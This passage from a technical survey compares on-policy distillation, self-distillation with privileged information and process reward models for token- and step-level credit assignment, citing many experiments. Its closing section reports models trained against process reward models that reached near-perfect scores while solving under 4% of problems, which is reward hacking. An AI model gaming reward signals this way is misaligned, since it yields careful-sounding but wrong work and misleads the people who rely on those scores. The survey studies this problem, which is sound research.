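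Another approach is to stop when the scores are no longer useful. *Prune-OPD* compares the student's and teacher's lists of most likely tokens. When the lists stop overlapping, it reduces the weight of later scores, and after severe drift it ends the answer early. *Prefix-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which proposes a rival method, tested Prune-OPD with R1-Distill-1.5B as the student and a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model as the teacher. Training was 4.91 times as fast, but the average score fell from 35.77 to 30.93. Evidently, some of what comes after the overlap drops is still useful.

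Training on only the beginning of each answer can work better. *Fast and Effective On-Policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) reports that this matched full OPD with 2 to 40 times less computation. The best length varies. In *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), training on the first 4,096 tokens gave worse results than the first 2,048. Li, Zuo and colleagues got their best results with limits of about 3,000 and 7,000 tokens.

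Gui and colleagues add up the teacher's average log-probability for each turn and end the attempt when the total falls below a threshold. They keep the turn that triggered the stop, since it may contain the mistake, and later restart the agent from a good earlier point. On the retail tasks, this matched full OPD while training 3.73 times as fast. With a more cautious setting, it was 2.34 times as fast and scored 1.3 points higher. The teacher's scores were therefore good enough for deciding when to abandon an attempt, which is easier than identifying exactly what went wrong.

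### Checking the teacher against the task

A more ambitious repair asks which of the teacher's preferences actually help the student to solve problems. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Aligned Distillation*, give each token a weight based on its predicted effect on the task reward. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The student answers a batch of problems, the teacher scores the tokens, and the student takes a temporary training step in which every token has the same starting weight.
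2. The temporary student answers another batch, and a program checks the final answers. GRPO then gives an estimate of how the model's parameters should change to earn more reward.
3. For each token in the first batch, the program calculates whether more weight on the teacher's score would have moved the student in that direction, and raises or lowers the weight accordingly.
4. The program discards the temporary step and trains the original student with the new weights.

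With ordinary gradient descent and a learning rate of $\eta$, the calculation in the third step is

$$I_t=-\eta\,\big\langle\nabla J(\theta^+),\,\nabla \ell_t(\theta)\big\rangle$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the student's parameters before the temporary step and $\theta^+$ those after it, $J$ is the expected reward, and $\ell_t$ is the distillation loss at token $t$. The angle brackets measure how closely the two gradients align. Because training lowers the loss, $I_t$ is positive when moving the student toward the teacher at that token should raise the reward. In one version the weights can become negative, which moves the student away from the teacher's predictions.

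With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher, the method beat the strongest alternative on six sets of competition mathematics problems by an average of 6.5 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 2.5 points for a 4-billion-parameter student. On a programming benchmark, Qwen3-1.7B scored 54.69%, 8.7 points ahead of the best alternative. The alternatives included methods that combine distillation with rewards, so the lead over plain OPD is at least as large. Chen and colleagues gave all the methods the same number of training answers, but their own method needs extra computation for the weights. A version that skips the temporary step needs less computation, and it did slightly better than the full method with the larger student.

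These gains are larger than those from clipping or normalisation, which suggests that much of what the teacher prefers is unrelated to success. But the method gets its extra information from final answers, not from the teacher. It also estimates how following the teacher at a token would affect the student's results on other problems, so a low weight doesn't show whether the token was right or wrong.

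A teacher's token scores are a poor substitute for a PRM for finding the error in a given solution, although they do point towards errors on average. The signal is strongest when the answer is failing, the teacher and student reason similarly, the student's text is still close to what the teacher would write, and the teacher gives the token a probability near zero. Even then, a large penalty is only a reason to look more closely at a passage, and someone still has to decide how much of the surrounding text to read before judging it.

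## Token scores when no stronger teacher exists

On-policy distillation needs a teacher that can do something the student can't, and a developer whose own model is the best available has no such teacher. A PRM can be trained without one, because its labels can come from people or from the model's own completions.

Self-distillation keeps the teacher but makes it the same model with extra information. The model first answers a problem as usual. It then reads the problem again together with something it didn't have before, such as a reference solution, an error message or a critique of its answer, and computes how probable each token of the original answer is now. With $x$ for the problem, $c$ for the extra text and $y_{<t}$ for the answer so far, the score of token $y_t$ is

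$$A_t=\log\pi(y_t\mid x,c,y_{<t})-\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Researchers call $c$ privileged information because the model sees it only during training. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the derivative of $3x^2+2x-5$ at $x=2$. The student sees only the question. The teacher's prompt adds a reference solution (the derivative is $6x+2$, so the answer is 14) and an instruction for the model to solve the problem in its own way. The program places the student's answer after this prompt and records the new probabilities, without the teacher writing anything.

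### Why hindsight could reveal credit

In the earlier sum from 1 to 20, the student gave the right number of pairs, 10, in 30% of its attempts and succeeded in 90% of those. After the wrong number, 20, it succeeded 25% of the time. So 61% of its successful attempts contain "10" at this point, but only 5% of its failed ones do. The log of the ratio between a token's share of successful attempts and its share of failed ones is +2.42 for "10" and −0.88 for "20", which ranks the two tokens correctly.

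Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, state the general rule, which uses the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Let $f_+(v)$ be how often token $v$ follows a given prefix in successful attempts, and $f_-(v)$ how often it follows that prefix in failed ones. The two are related by

$$\log\frac{f_+(v)}{f_-(v)}=\log\frac{\text{odds of success after writing }v}{\text{odds of success before writing }v}$$

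A teacher that knew both distributions could rank tokens by value without sampling any completions.

Tan and Hong (2026) prove in *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* that moving the student towards the successful distribution at a prefix never lowers its chance of success from that prefix. The gain is larger when the possible next tokens differ more in value. In the example, a student that wrote "10" 61% of the time would raise its chance of success from 44.5% to 64.4%.

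The argument holds only if a model that has read a hint gives tokens the same probabilities they have in its own successful attempts, which isn't guaranteed. If the hint is a reference solution that uses a different method or wording, the model may give a good answer a lower probability because it doesn't look like the reference.

### Learning from reference solutions and error messages

Zhao and colleagues call their method On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD). They trained three Qwen3 models on up to 30,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. OPSD needed one 1,024-token answer per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000 tokens each. The table shows average accuracy on the AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 mathematics competitions.

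| Model | Before training | Imitating the solutions | GRPO, peak | OPSD, step 100 | OPSD, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

OPSD's gain over GRPO is large for the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters. For the other two, OPSD is ahead by less than a point, and only when the researchers pick the best results after the fact. Part of the gap for the smallest model comes from a weakness of GRPO. Within 100 steps, more than half of its batches contained no differences in reward between answers to the same problem, so the model learned nothing from them.

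In the OPSD experiment, the student wrote its answers with Qwen3's thinking mode off, while the teacher scored them with it on, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reference solutions. Those solutions came from a more powerful model, so the experiment still relied on a stronger teacher, though only outside the training loop.

Zhao and colleagues found that words connecting parts of the reasoning could produce larger disagreements than numbers and mathematical symbols, and that these stylistic tokens dominated training. They capped the contribution of each possible token, which kept the smallest model's accuracy from collapsing.

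In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) give the teacher information that doesn't have to come from a stronger model. Their method, SDPO, shows it an error message from a failed program or a successful attempt by the same model. In one example, the model writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, using `range(1, n + 1)`, and gets the feedback "Don't include n." The teacher penalized only a few tokens and identified the mistake, even though the feedback contained no corrected code.

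On a set of competitive programming problems, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. On science questions and tool use, where the only extra information was a successful attempt, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. SDPO scored higher in seven of the ten comparisons behind those averages, but one of them, an Olmo model on chemistry questions, accounts for about 70% of the total difference. Hübotter and colleagues also found that the gains on programming grew with model size, which makes sense if the teacher has to work out what an error message implies.

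### Starting from right-or-wrong rewards

Tan and Hong's method, SSOPD, needs only a check on the final answer. When GRPO's answers to a problem include both right and wrong ones, SSOPD shows the teacher the shortest correct answer and has it score the opening tokens of the longest wrong one. The short answer shows a quick route to success, and the long one suggests that the model started down a path it couldn't easily leave. SSOPD adds this training signal to GRPO with a weight of

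$$\lambda=\lambda_0\cdot 4p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of correct answers and $\lambda_0$ is normally 0.5. The weight is 0.5 when half the answers are right, 0.375 when two of eight are, and zero when all are right or all are wrong. SSOPD therefore can't help with problems that the model never solves.

On the three competitions in the table, SSOPD averaged 65.6 with Qwen3-8B, 1.6 points above GRPO and 0.8 above OPSD. Its lead over GRPO was only 0.3 points with Qwen3-4B and 0.6 with Qwen3-1.7B, and OPSD beat SSOPD on both of these smaller models. Small models seem to benefit more from an outside solution than from their own successes.

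Even the 1.6 points are uncertain. Tan and Hong's figures for GRPO and OPSD match those of Zhao and colleagues to the decimal on every benchmark, which suggests that Tan and Hong reused published results instead of running the methods side by side. Their method is also sensitive to its weight, $\lambda_0$. On HMMT with Qwen3-4B, only two of the four values they tried beat GRPO's 44.4.

He, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Zero*, also start from right-or-wrong rewards, but they first train the model to make use of them. The training has two phases:

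1. The model answers a problem, and a program checks the result. After a wrong answer, the program adds "Wait, this response is not correct, let me start over." After a right one, it asks for a rephrasing. The model then writes a revised answer, and the researchers fine-tune it on 6,000 examples with correct revisions.
2. A frozen copy of this model becomes the teacher. It sees the student's complete answer and the phrase that marks it as right or wrong, then scores every token of the answer.

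Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average on eight mathematics and programming benchmarks rose from 49.8 to 57.6 in the first phase and to 60.3 in the second. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct's average rose from 41.1 to 50.3 and then to 51.5. With a similar number of generated answers, GRPO reached 53.1 for Qwen and 44.8 for Olmo, though it might have improved with longer training.

Most of the gain thus came before training used any token scores. The second phase mainly shortened the answers, by about half. It also depended on the first phase, since token scores from the untrained model brought only marginal improvements. That model was poor at revision. A second attempt raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 by 1.1 points, compared with 5.0 points after the first phase.

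He et al. report that in wrong answers, most of the disagreement between teacher and student fell on a few tokens, while in correct answers it was spread more evenly. In one geometry solution, the teacher penalised a faulty symmetry argument. This is encouraging, but they didn't measure how often the heavily penalised tokens were the mistaken ones.

They limited the study to models that give fairly short answers. With reasoning models, a teacher that knows the solution may penalise useful exploration as well as mistakes. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of self-distillation, describes results in which privileged information lowered the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 17% in relative terms but helped models trained to answer directly.

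### Three checks from Salesforce

Nguyen and colleagues, from the American software company Salesforce, argue that nobody should treat these scores as credit for a token without answering three questions:

- Does the score track success?
- Does the score still work if the feedback wasn't written about the answer it is used to score?
- What does the training loss do with the score?

One experiment tested gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, on AIME 2025. For each answer, a separate language model read the reference solution and wrote two explanations, one helpful and one plausible but wrong. A token's score was its log-probability given the helpful explanation minus its log-probability given the wrong one. This score has the same form as the ideal log ratio, which compares the token's probability in successful attempts with its probability in failed ones.

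To see whether the score tracked success, the researchers averaged it over each answer and compared correct answers with incorrect ones. The correct answer had the higher average 50.5% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. A language model given the same information and asked to choose the better of two solutions was right in 51 of 54 cases. The information was therefore enough to tell good answers from bad ones, but the token probabilities didn't reflect it.

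A simpler score compares the teacher that has the helpful explanation with the student. It averaged −0.033 for correct answers and −0.050 for incorrect ones. Training on it would discourage most correct answers, and only slightly less than it would discourage incorrect ones.

Nguyen and colleagues are a little too strict in treating a good average as the minimum that accurate token scores must achieve. Under their own mathematics, the scale of a valid score can differ from one prefix to the next, so the average could be misleading for an answer that recovers from an early mistake. Even so, the result shows no sign of useful credit in this experiment.

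The second check concerns feedback written about the answer being scored. A critique that warns against dividing by 4 shares words with an answer that divides by 4, so the score may partly measure how well the texts match. With this feedback, correct answers scored higher than incorrect ones 58.8% of the time. The researchers then used feedback on a different answer to the same problem. One version gave 51.2%, and another gave 41.6% across all problems but 58.7% when they compared only answers to the same problem. Using feedback on a different answer avoids the text-matching issue, but it didn't produce a reliable score.

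For the third check, they trained the model with GRPO alone and with five ways of adding the token scores to the outcome reward. GRPO alone reached 64.2% on AIME 2025, while the other five runs reached between 24.2% and 33.9%. Accuracy was this low even in the three runs where a token score couldn't reverse the direction set by the outcome. The models trained with token scores completed their answers more often than the GRPO-only model did, so unfinished answers don't explain their lower accuracy.

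In a separate run, the tenth of tokens at which the model was most uncertain carried 57% to 71% of the total absolute token advantage. Concentrating on uncertain tokens isn't harmful in itself. Guo and colleagues improved GRPO by updating only low-probability tokens, but they used the outcome to decide the direction of the update. Here, the large corrections at uncertain tokens came from a score that couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

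A standard way to reduce noise is to subtract from each token's score the average score of all the tokens the student might have written at that position. But if that average is −0.2, a score of −0.1 becomes +0.1, and the student learns to write the token more often even though the teacher gave it a lower probability than the student did.

The same first check gave a very different result with Qwen3-8B on biology questions, where the teacher was told only the correct answer. With thinking mode off, correct answers had the higher average score 92.4% of the time, and training raised accuracy from 31.5% to 58.3%. With thinking mode on, correct answers had the higher average 81.3% of the time, and accuracy rose from 26.3% to 54.3%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that developers should validate privileged scores before using them as credit, and that comparing average scores in this way is a practical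 first step.

The comparison takes little compute and would have predicted both outcomes, but two cases aren't enough to establish it as a test. The cases differed in model, subject, feedback and training method, and the AIME runs used only one random seed each. The helpful texts also hid some numbers and often gave formatting advice, while the wrong ones didn't, so the scores may have been affected by differences in presentation. A good average also doesn't show that the score finds errors, since a teacher that knows the answer can favour correct solutions simply because they end with it.

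### Finding the error takes a search

Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, tested whether the scores find errors. They collected wrong answers to logic puzzles and competition mathematics problems. One language model marked the sentences that contained errors, and the researchers kept those that two other models confirmed. They then measured whether the extra information changed the teacher's predictions more just after the first error than elsewhere in the same answer, and whether it made the student's tokens there less probable. To remove the effect of having more text in the prompt, they subtracted the result they got with a solution or critique taken from another problem.

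The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B as both student and teacher, with the range across one set of puzzles and two sets of mathematics problems. The middle columns are in units of the score's usual standard deviation within an answer. The last column shows how often a critique quoted a sentence within five sentences of a real error.

| Extra information | Shift at the error (should be positive) | Change for the student's tokens (should be negative) | Critiques that found an error |
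|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | −0.17 to +0.14 | −0.14 to +0.17 | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B's own critique | +0.16 to +0.25 | −0.14 to −0.07 | 18–21% |
| GPT-5.2's critique | +0.75 to +0.99 | −0.90 to −0.54 | 57–67% |

The reference solution produced almost no useful signal at the errors, even with a larger teacher of 8 billion parameters. Maniparambil and colleagues argue that finding an error is a search, which requires comparing the answer with the reference until the point where the reasoning breaks down. A model makes this comparison when it writes a critique, but not when it only computes the probability of each next token. The teacher can then turn the critique into token scores. With GPT-5.2's critiques, the teacher was also more likely to predict words such as "Wait" and "But" after an error.

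GPT-5.2 had the same reference solution as the scoring teacher but is a much stronger model. It was also one of the two models that confirmed the errors, which may have made its critiques look somewhat more accurate than they were. The student's own critiques helped far less than GPT-5.2's. Olmo-3-32B-Think did better as its own critic, with shifts of +0.40 to +0.54, so self-criticism may become more useful as models improve.

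Other work supports the distinction between helping a model solve a problem and helping it teach. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares 16 kinds of extra information on three sets of agent tasks. How much the information helped the teacher solve a task did not reliably predict how much the student would learn. A strong signal aimed at the student's errors was a better predictor. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) reports experiments in which about 3% of tokens carried 52% of the total signal. Some students in those experiments learned the teacher's habits as well as its mathematics, and began to write phrases such as "the given solution" when they had been given only a question.

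### A critique organised by steps

If the teacher needs a critique, someone has to decide how to organise it. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (ICML workshop, 2026) compares three training signals: GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward, self-distillation with a reference solution, and self-distillation with a critique that follows the student's own steps.

The student has to number its steps. A larger model, QwQ-32B, is given the reference solution and judges each step. If the answer is wrong, its critique copies the steps before the first error, rewrites the wrong step correctly in the student's style, and completes the solution from there. The student model then reads this critique and scores the original answer.

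Suppose a student adding the numbers from 1 to 20 pairs them to make 21, then makes the usual mistake of writing "There are 20 such pairs". The critique repeats the student's first line about the pairs, changes "20" to "10", and finishes with 210. When the teacher scores the original answer, the first line keeps a high probability because it matches the critique word for word. For the number of pairs, the teacher gives "10" a high probability, so the student's "20" gets a large penalty.

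The paper attributes this to copying. Language models tend to continue a passage the way it continued earlier in their prompt. When a critique quoted the whole answer, including the wrong step, and then added a correction, the teacher mostly copied the mistake and gave its tokens positive scores. When a critique confirmed that an answer was correct without repeating it, the teacher favoured other wordings and penalised correct steps. A reference solution leads the teacher to penalise correct steps throughout the answer, because its wording and approach differ from the student's even where the student is right. Copying may also explain why Self-Distillation Zero needs its first phase, since its teacher reads the whole wrong answer before scoring it.

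Maniparambil and colleagues also used critiques that quoted the student's incorrect sentence, but got better results. They measured the tokens just after that sentence, where the student should have backtracked, as well as the incorrect tokens. Quoting a mistake could plausibly raise the probability that the teacher assigns both to the mistake and to a correction right after it.

Training with step-by-step critiques beat GRPO by 16.1 points, and training with reference solutions beat it by 5.3. The evidence is thin because the researchers trained on 282 problems from one dataset, tested on 30, and reported the best checkpoint for each measure. The abstract describes the result as "PRM-like credit assignment" without a reward model, but the experiment didn't include a PRM, so it can't show whether critiques assign credit better or worse than a PRM does. Training with critiques also required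 a strong critic to write a new critique for every answer, while a reference solution can be reused.

The method gives every token a score, but the scores come from judgements about steps. QwQ-32B has to find the first wrong step in a numbered list, much as the annotators of ProcessBench did. Maniparambil and colleagues numbered sentences instead, so their critics judged smaller units. In both cases a model had to read a complete claim before it could reject it, which supports the view that a judge needs a unit to assess.

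A poorly chosen boundary probably does less damage here than in a PRM. If the student had put its first two lines in one step, a PRM's low score would cover both. A critic could keep the pairing and change only "20" to "10", so the penalty would still fall on "20". The critic uses the steps to decide what to judge, but the wording of its correction determines which tokens are penalized.

*Can We Trust the Teacher?* (2026) gives the step a more definite role. Its method decides whether to reward or penalise each step, and by how much in total, without using the privileged teacher. The teacher's scores only divide that credit among the step's tokens. A misleading teacher could still emphasise the wrong token, but it couldn't turn a penalty for the step into a reward.

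## Step-level and token-level training compared and combined

The best reward signal depends on whether a developer wants to rank finished answers, guide a search or train a model. On-policy distillation is mainly a training method, because a developer who can run a stronger teacher on every question can use the teacher's answers instead. Learned value estimates and implicit PRMs don't need a teacher, so they are alternatives to step-level PRMs for all three uses.

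Few experiments compare step-level and token-level signals on the same model with the same data and compute. Most evidence comes from studies that vary one kind of signal or combine the two.

### Ranking finished answers

PRMs first proved useful for ranking. On 224 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, Lightman and colleagues' PRM again chose better among 100 answers than an ORM or a majority vote. Token-level scores can also rank answers. In one of the few fairly direct comparisons, Yuan and colleagues found that their implicit PRM ranked answers to MATH problems better than their reimplementation of Math-Shepherd did.

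A distillation teacher's probabilities are much less reliable for ranking. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) compared teachers' scores for correct and incorrect answers to the same problem. On some tasks, the teacher gave the incorrect answer the higher score more than half the time, and doubling the teacher's size reduced such errors by only a few percentage points.

Dedicated PRMs also help less when the model writing the answers is strong. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is PRM Necessary?*, had the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B answer competition problems up to 64 times each. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM then picked one answer per problem. With 64 answers, it tied with majority voting on all three sets of problems for both models. Both methods left room for improvement. On AIME 2025, they chose correctly for 76.7% of problems, although 93.3% had at least one correct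 answer among the 64.

This failure may be partly due to the ranking rule. Feng and colleagues scored each answer by its lowest-scoring step, which works poorly for self-correcting models.

The same study found that reasoning models judge steps better than PRMs do. On ProcessBench, QwQ-32B reached an average F1 of 83.7 and DeepSeek-R1 reached 83.5, compared with 78.3 for the 72-billion-parameter PRM, although neither reasoning model had been trained as a PRM. Both wrote out their analysis before giving a verdict, which helps but can't fully explain their scores, because an ordinary Qwen model the same size as QwQ-32B reached only 49.3 when prompted to judge the same way.

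To test the effect of outcome rewards more directly, Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on final answers alone. Its ability to find errors improved as its accuracy did, and often improved first. This is good evidence that a model can learn to judge steps without step labels. It doesn't show that steps are unnecessary, since the solutions in ProcessBench are already divided into steps.

Using the reasoning models to rank their own answers helped a little. With 64 answers per problem, QwQ-32B solved one more problem on each AIME exam than it did with majority voting. But on one hard problem it accepted 55 of its 64 answers, and only two of those 55 were correct. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 39 answers to the same problem, and ten were correct.

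### Guiding a search

A search has to score unfinished answers, so it needs points at which to stop and compare them. Segmentation is therefore harder to avoid in search than in ranking, although the stopping points don't have to come at the end of a complete thought.

*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) suggests that PRMs still work poorly with reasoning models. In tests on seven language models, PRM guidance improved the performance of instruction-tuned mathematical models but misguided reasoning models. The title attributes this failure to the difference between the text PRMs learned from and the text they have to score.

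In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that PRMs trained on mathematics did about as well on programming as those trained on code. They recommend best-of-N as a practical choice when computing power is limited.

*A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) uses a PRM to revise answers instead. The PRM scores every step, and the model rewrites the answer from the lowest-scoring one. This use needs steps because the model has to restart from a sensible point. It also needs a separate way to choose which answers to revise, since even a flawless answer has a lowest-scoring step.

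### The closest comparison in training

In *OPDSearch+*, Ye, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions using a search engine. They compared OPD with five reinforcement-learning schemes, including PRIME's token rewards and one that rewards each turn.

OPD stayed stable for more than 420 updates. PRIME was also stable but levelled off below the best result of OPD followed by reinforcement learning. The turn-level scheme failed within 40 to 70 updates.

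The comparison gives OPD an advantage, because only OPD had a 14-billion-parameter teacher and its best result included a second stage of training. The paper also classes the turn-level scheme as reward shaping, not as a trained PRM. Judging each search turn improved FaithMed's models, so turns aren't necessarily a bad unit for rewards.

The table gives the share of questions answered exactly right. Single-hop questions need one fact, while multi-hop questions need several.

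| Training of the 3B model | Single-hop | Multi-hop | All seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on outcomes | 51.4% | 23.1% | 35.2% |
| OPD | 44.3% | 30.8% | 36.6% |
| Both at once | 44.4% | 30.8% | 36.6% |
| Imitation of the teacher, then reinforcement learning | 50.5% | 35.4% | 41.9% |
| OPD, then reinforcement learning | 52.0% | 38.1% | 44.0% |

OPD alone was only slightly better than outcome rewards overall, and worse on single-hop questions. Using the two in sequence produced the large gain. Most of that gain also appeared when the student first imitated the teacher's correct answers, without any token scores on its own text. OPD added about two points to that.

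### Outcome rewards to explore, token scores to transfer

*Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Sang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the order matters. They call a reward for the final answer sparse and a teacher's token scores dense. They argue that sparse rewards work best on a model strong enough to discover better solutions, while dense scores work best for compressing what that model learned into a smaller one. So if problems with checkable answers are scarce, a developer should use them to train the teacher first.

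The test used Qwen3-1.7B as the student. In the main method, an 8-billion-parameter teacher was first trained with GRPO. The student then learned to imitate the teacher's answers, and after that learned from the teacher's scores on the student's own answers. The table shows the effect of removing each stage.

| Training of the 1.7B student | MATH | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the student, no teacher | 75.9 | 19.8 | 17.1 |
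| Full method | 79.3 | 25.2 | 20.2 |
| Without GRPO on the teacher | 71.5 | 15.0 | 10.6 |
| Without imitation | 77.6 | 23.0 | 18.9 |
| Without OPD | 76.0 | 22.4 | 19.4 |

In the third row, the untrained teacher was larger than the student and scored every token, yet the student ended up worse than one trained with a single right-or-wrong reward per answer. Dense feedback is therefore not enough, and what the teacher has learned matters more than how often it gives a score. This casts doubt on Thinking Machines Lab's explanation that OPD learns quickly because its feedback contains more information.

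The same ordering held for a Llama student with a 70-billion-parameter teacher and for a Qwen student that wrote code. In the code experiment, results with the untrained teacher were within a point of GRPO's, so the benefit of training the teacher varies.

Outcome rewards can further improve the student after distillation. Sang and colleagues used half the problems for the teacher and the distillation, then trained the student with GRPO on the other half. Its MATH score rose from 75.4 to 78.5, whereas further training on the first half raised it only to 75.7. But using all the problems for the teacher and the distillation gave 79.3, so holding some back brought no overall benefit.

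The experiments held the number of labelled problems constant but not the compute, and training an 8-billion-parameter teacher takes more compute than training the student directly. They also didn't include a PRM. A PRM would fit most naturally in training the teacher, which has no better model to copy.

### Filtering the teacher's scores by progress

Yang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, use changes in the student's chance of success to find useful passages that the teacher penalises:

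1. The program divides the student's answer at words that signal reflection, such as "Wait", with at least three sentences between cuts.
2. At each cut, the student tries eight times to give a final answer. The change in its success rate is the progress made in that segment.
3. The program merges neighbouring segments if they all made progress or all lost ground.
4. It ranks the merged segments by progress and by average disagreement with the teacher. Where the two rankings conflict most, it ignores the teacher's scores, for up to about 30% of the segments.

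In one of their examples, an isosceles triangle has two sides of length 5 and a base of 8. The student wrongly considers a triangle with sides 5, 8 and 8, which lowers its success rate by 12.5 percentage points. It then returns to the correct triangle, which raises the rate by 62.5 points. The teacher disagrees more with the correction (0.075) than with the mistake (0.049).

With R1-Distill-1.5B as the student and JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, filtering raised the average score on three benchmarks from 32.6 with plain OPD to 35.1. The whole gain came from the two AIME exams, where it amounts to nine more correct answers in 240 attempts. With a Qwen3-1.7B student, the average rose by only 0.4 points.

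The choice of segments had a far larger effect. Without merging, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 17.5%, compared with 32.5% for the full method and 28.3% for plain OPD. The student scored 22.5% before training, so filtering over badly chosen segments made it worse. But on OlympiadBench, the version without merging was about one point better.

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to noise, because eight attempts give only a rough success rate and merging removes the estimates at the internal boundaries. But something else also seems to be involved. In their measurements, the two rankings agreed for only about 20% to 27% of neighbouring pairs without merging, whereas pure noise should give about 50%. With merging, agreement rose to between 55% and 73%.

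This method brings back segments, but they aren't steps that each contain a complete inference. Their boundaries depend partly on wording and partly on where the student's chance of success changes direction. The combination also needs problems with known answers, which plain OPD doesn't.

### Step scores when every answer is wrong

GRPO provides no training signal on a problem when all the sampled answers are wrong. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that this happened with 45.6% of MATH training problems for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its method uses a PRM only on those problems, and ordinary GRPO when the sample contains both right and wrong answers.

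With the PRM, each token gets the sum of the scores for its own step and all later steps, and the program then normalises these sums across the group. The table gives the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO, a variant without a PRM | 26.6% |
| PRM score for the whole answer, on every problem | 10.0% |
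| PRM score for the whole answer, only when all answers fail | 26.7% |
| Step scores on every problem | 21.7% |
| Step scores only when all answers fail, without later steps | 25.3% |
| Step scores only when all answers fail, with later steps (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

In VeriGate, restricting the PRM to failed groups helped most. Step-level credit helped much less, and a single PRM score for the whole answer did better than step scores that ignored later steps. VeriGate beat the best method without a PRM by only 1.2 points. The paper's headline gain of about 20% is an average of relative improvements that depends heavily on one benchmark, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose from 42.0% to 43.6%.

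VeriGate depends on explicit steps, and Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that poor segmentation can weaken its credit assignment. Adding up later scores also brings back the incentive to pad answers, because an extra step with a positive score raises the totals of all the steps before it. Normalising within the group doesn't remove this advantage, because it cancels only changes that affect every answer equally.

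*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses PRM scores alongside the outcome and adjusts the scores according to whether the answer was right. In its tests with four rollouts per problem, this was more reliable than adjusting all the scores together or discarding answers with incoherent steps.

### Pooling token scores over longer units

*GR-OPD* (2026) adds up the teacher's scores over the whole answer and gives the result to every token, so that a later mistake counts against the choice that caused it. Suppose a correct answer has token scores of −0.2, +0.1 and +0.3, and a wrong one has +0.1, −0.9 and −0.4. With separate scores, the wrong answer's first token looks better. With totals, every token in the correct answer gets +0.2 and every token in the wrong answer gets −1.2, so the correct answer's first token looks better.

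This method doesn't use steps, but it shares GRPO's weakness of giving every token in an answer the same credit. Pooling also can't correct a consistent bias in the teacher. In the earlier bookshelf example, the harmless word "four" scored −2.30 and a wrong number scored −0.92. If each is in a 20-token line whose other tokens score zero, the line averages are −0.12 and −0.05, so the harmless line still scores worse. Pooling helps only if the wrong number leads to more penalties within the same unit.

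*Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) argues for pooling over steps defined by meaning. It points out that token scores can change with spacing, capitalisation or how a tokenizer splits a word, while the change in value across a complete step stays the same and is easier to estimate. This is a good argument for units longer than a token, but it doesn't justify boundaries that follow meaning, because any fixed stretch of text has the same advantages.

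*Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) divides answers into blocks of tokens without regard to meaning. The blocks determine which parts of an answer receive teacher supervision, but the scores within them are still ordinary token scores.

*Step-Level On-Policy Distillation* (2026) has the teacher write its own version of each step in the student's answer, starting from the text the student had produced before that step. A program splits the answer into steps at paragraph breaks and headings such as "Step", or after 1,024 tokens if it finds neither. The student learns from a coherent passage instead of separate corrections to its tokens, but the method again relies on formatting.

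Steps have clearer boundaries in agent tasks. In *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), a PRM reads each turn and what happened next, such as a user's correction or a tool's output. If this shows how the agent could have done better, the PRM writes a hint of one to three sentences. A teacher from the student's model family, with the hint in its prompt, then scores the turn's tokens. *HindSearch* (2026) uses the same mechanism, but only on the tokens of search actions in failed attempts. In both papers, as with QwQ-32B's step-by-step critiques, a model judges a unit longer than a token, and token scores pass that judgement on to the student.

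### Reward hacking under both signals

Evidence of reward hacking is strongest for learned PRMs. According to *Reward Under Attack*, leading PRMs often fail to detect deliberately corrupted reasoning and reward answers that merely sound careful. Models trained to maximise the PRMs' scores achieved nearly perfect ones but answered fewer than 4% of problems correctly.

Agrawal and colleagues checked for hacking with a second PRM. On a set of very hard problems, they used a Qwen PRM's score for the whole answer as the training reward. The trained model averaged 0.51 from that PRM but only 0.03 from Math-Shepherd, which wasn't used in training. VeriGate's scores were 0.20 and 0.14. The smaller gap suggests less hacking, but both models got fewer than 2% of the answers right, so VeriGate's better-looking reasoning didn't lead to more correct answers.

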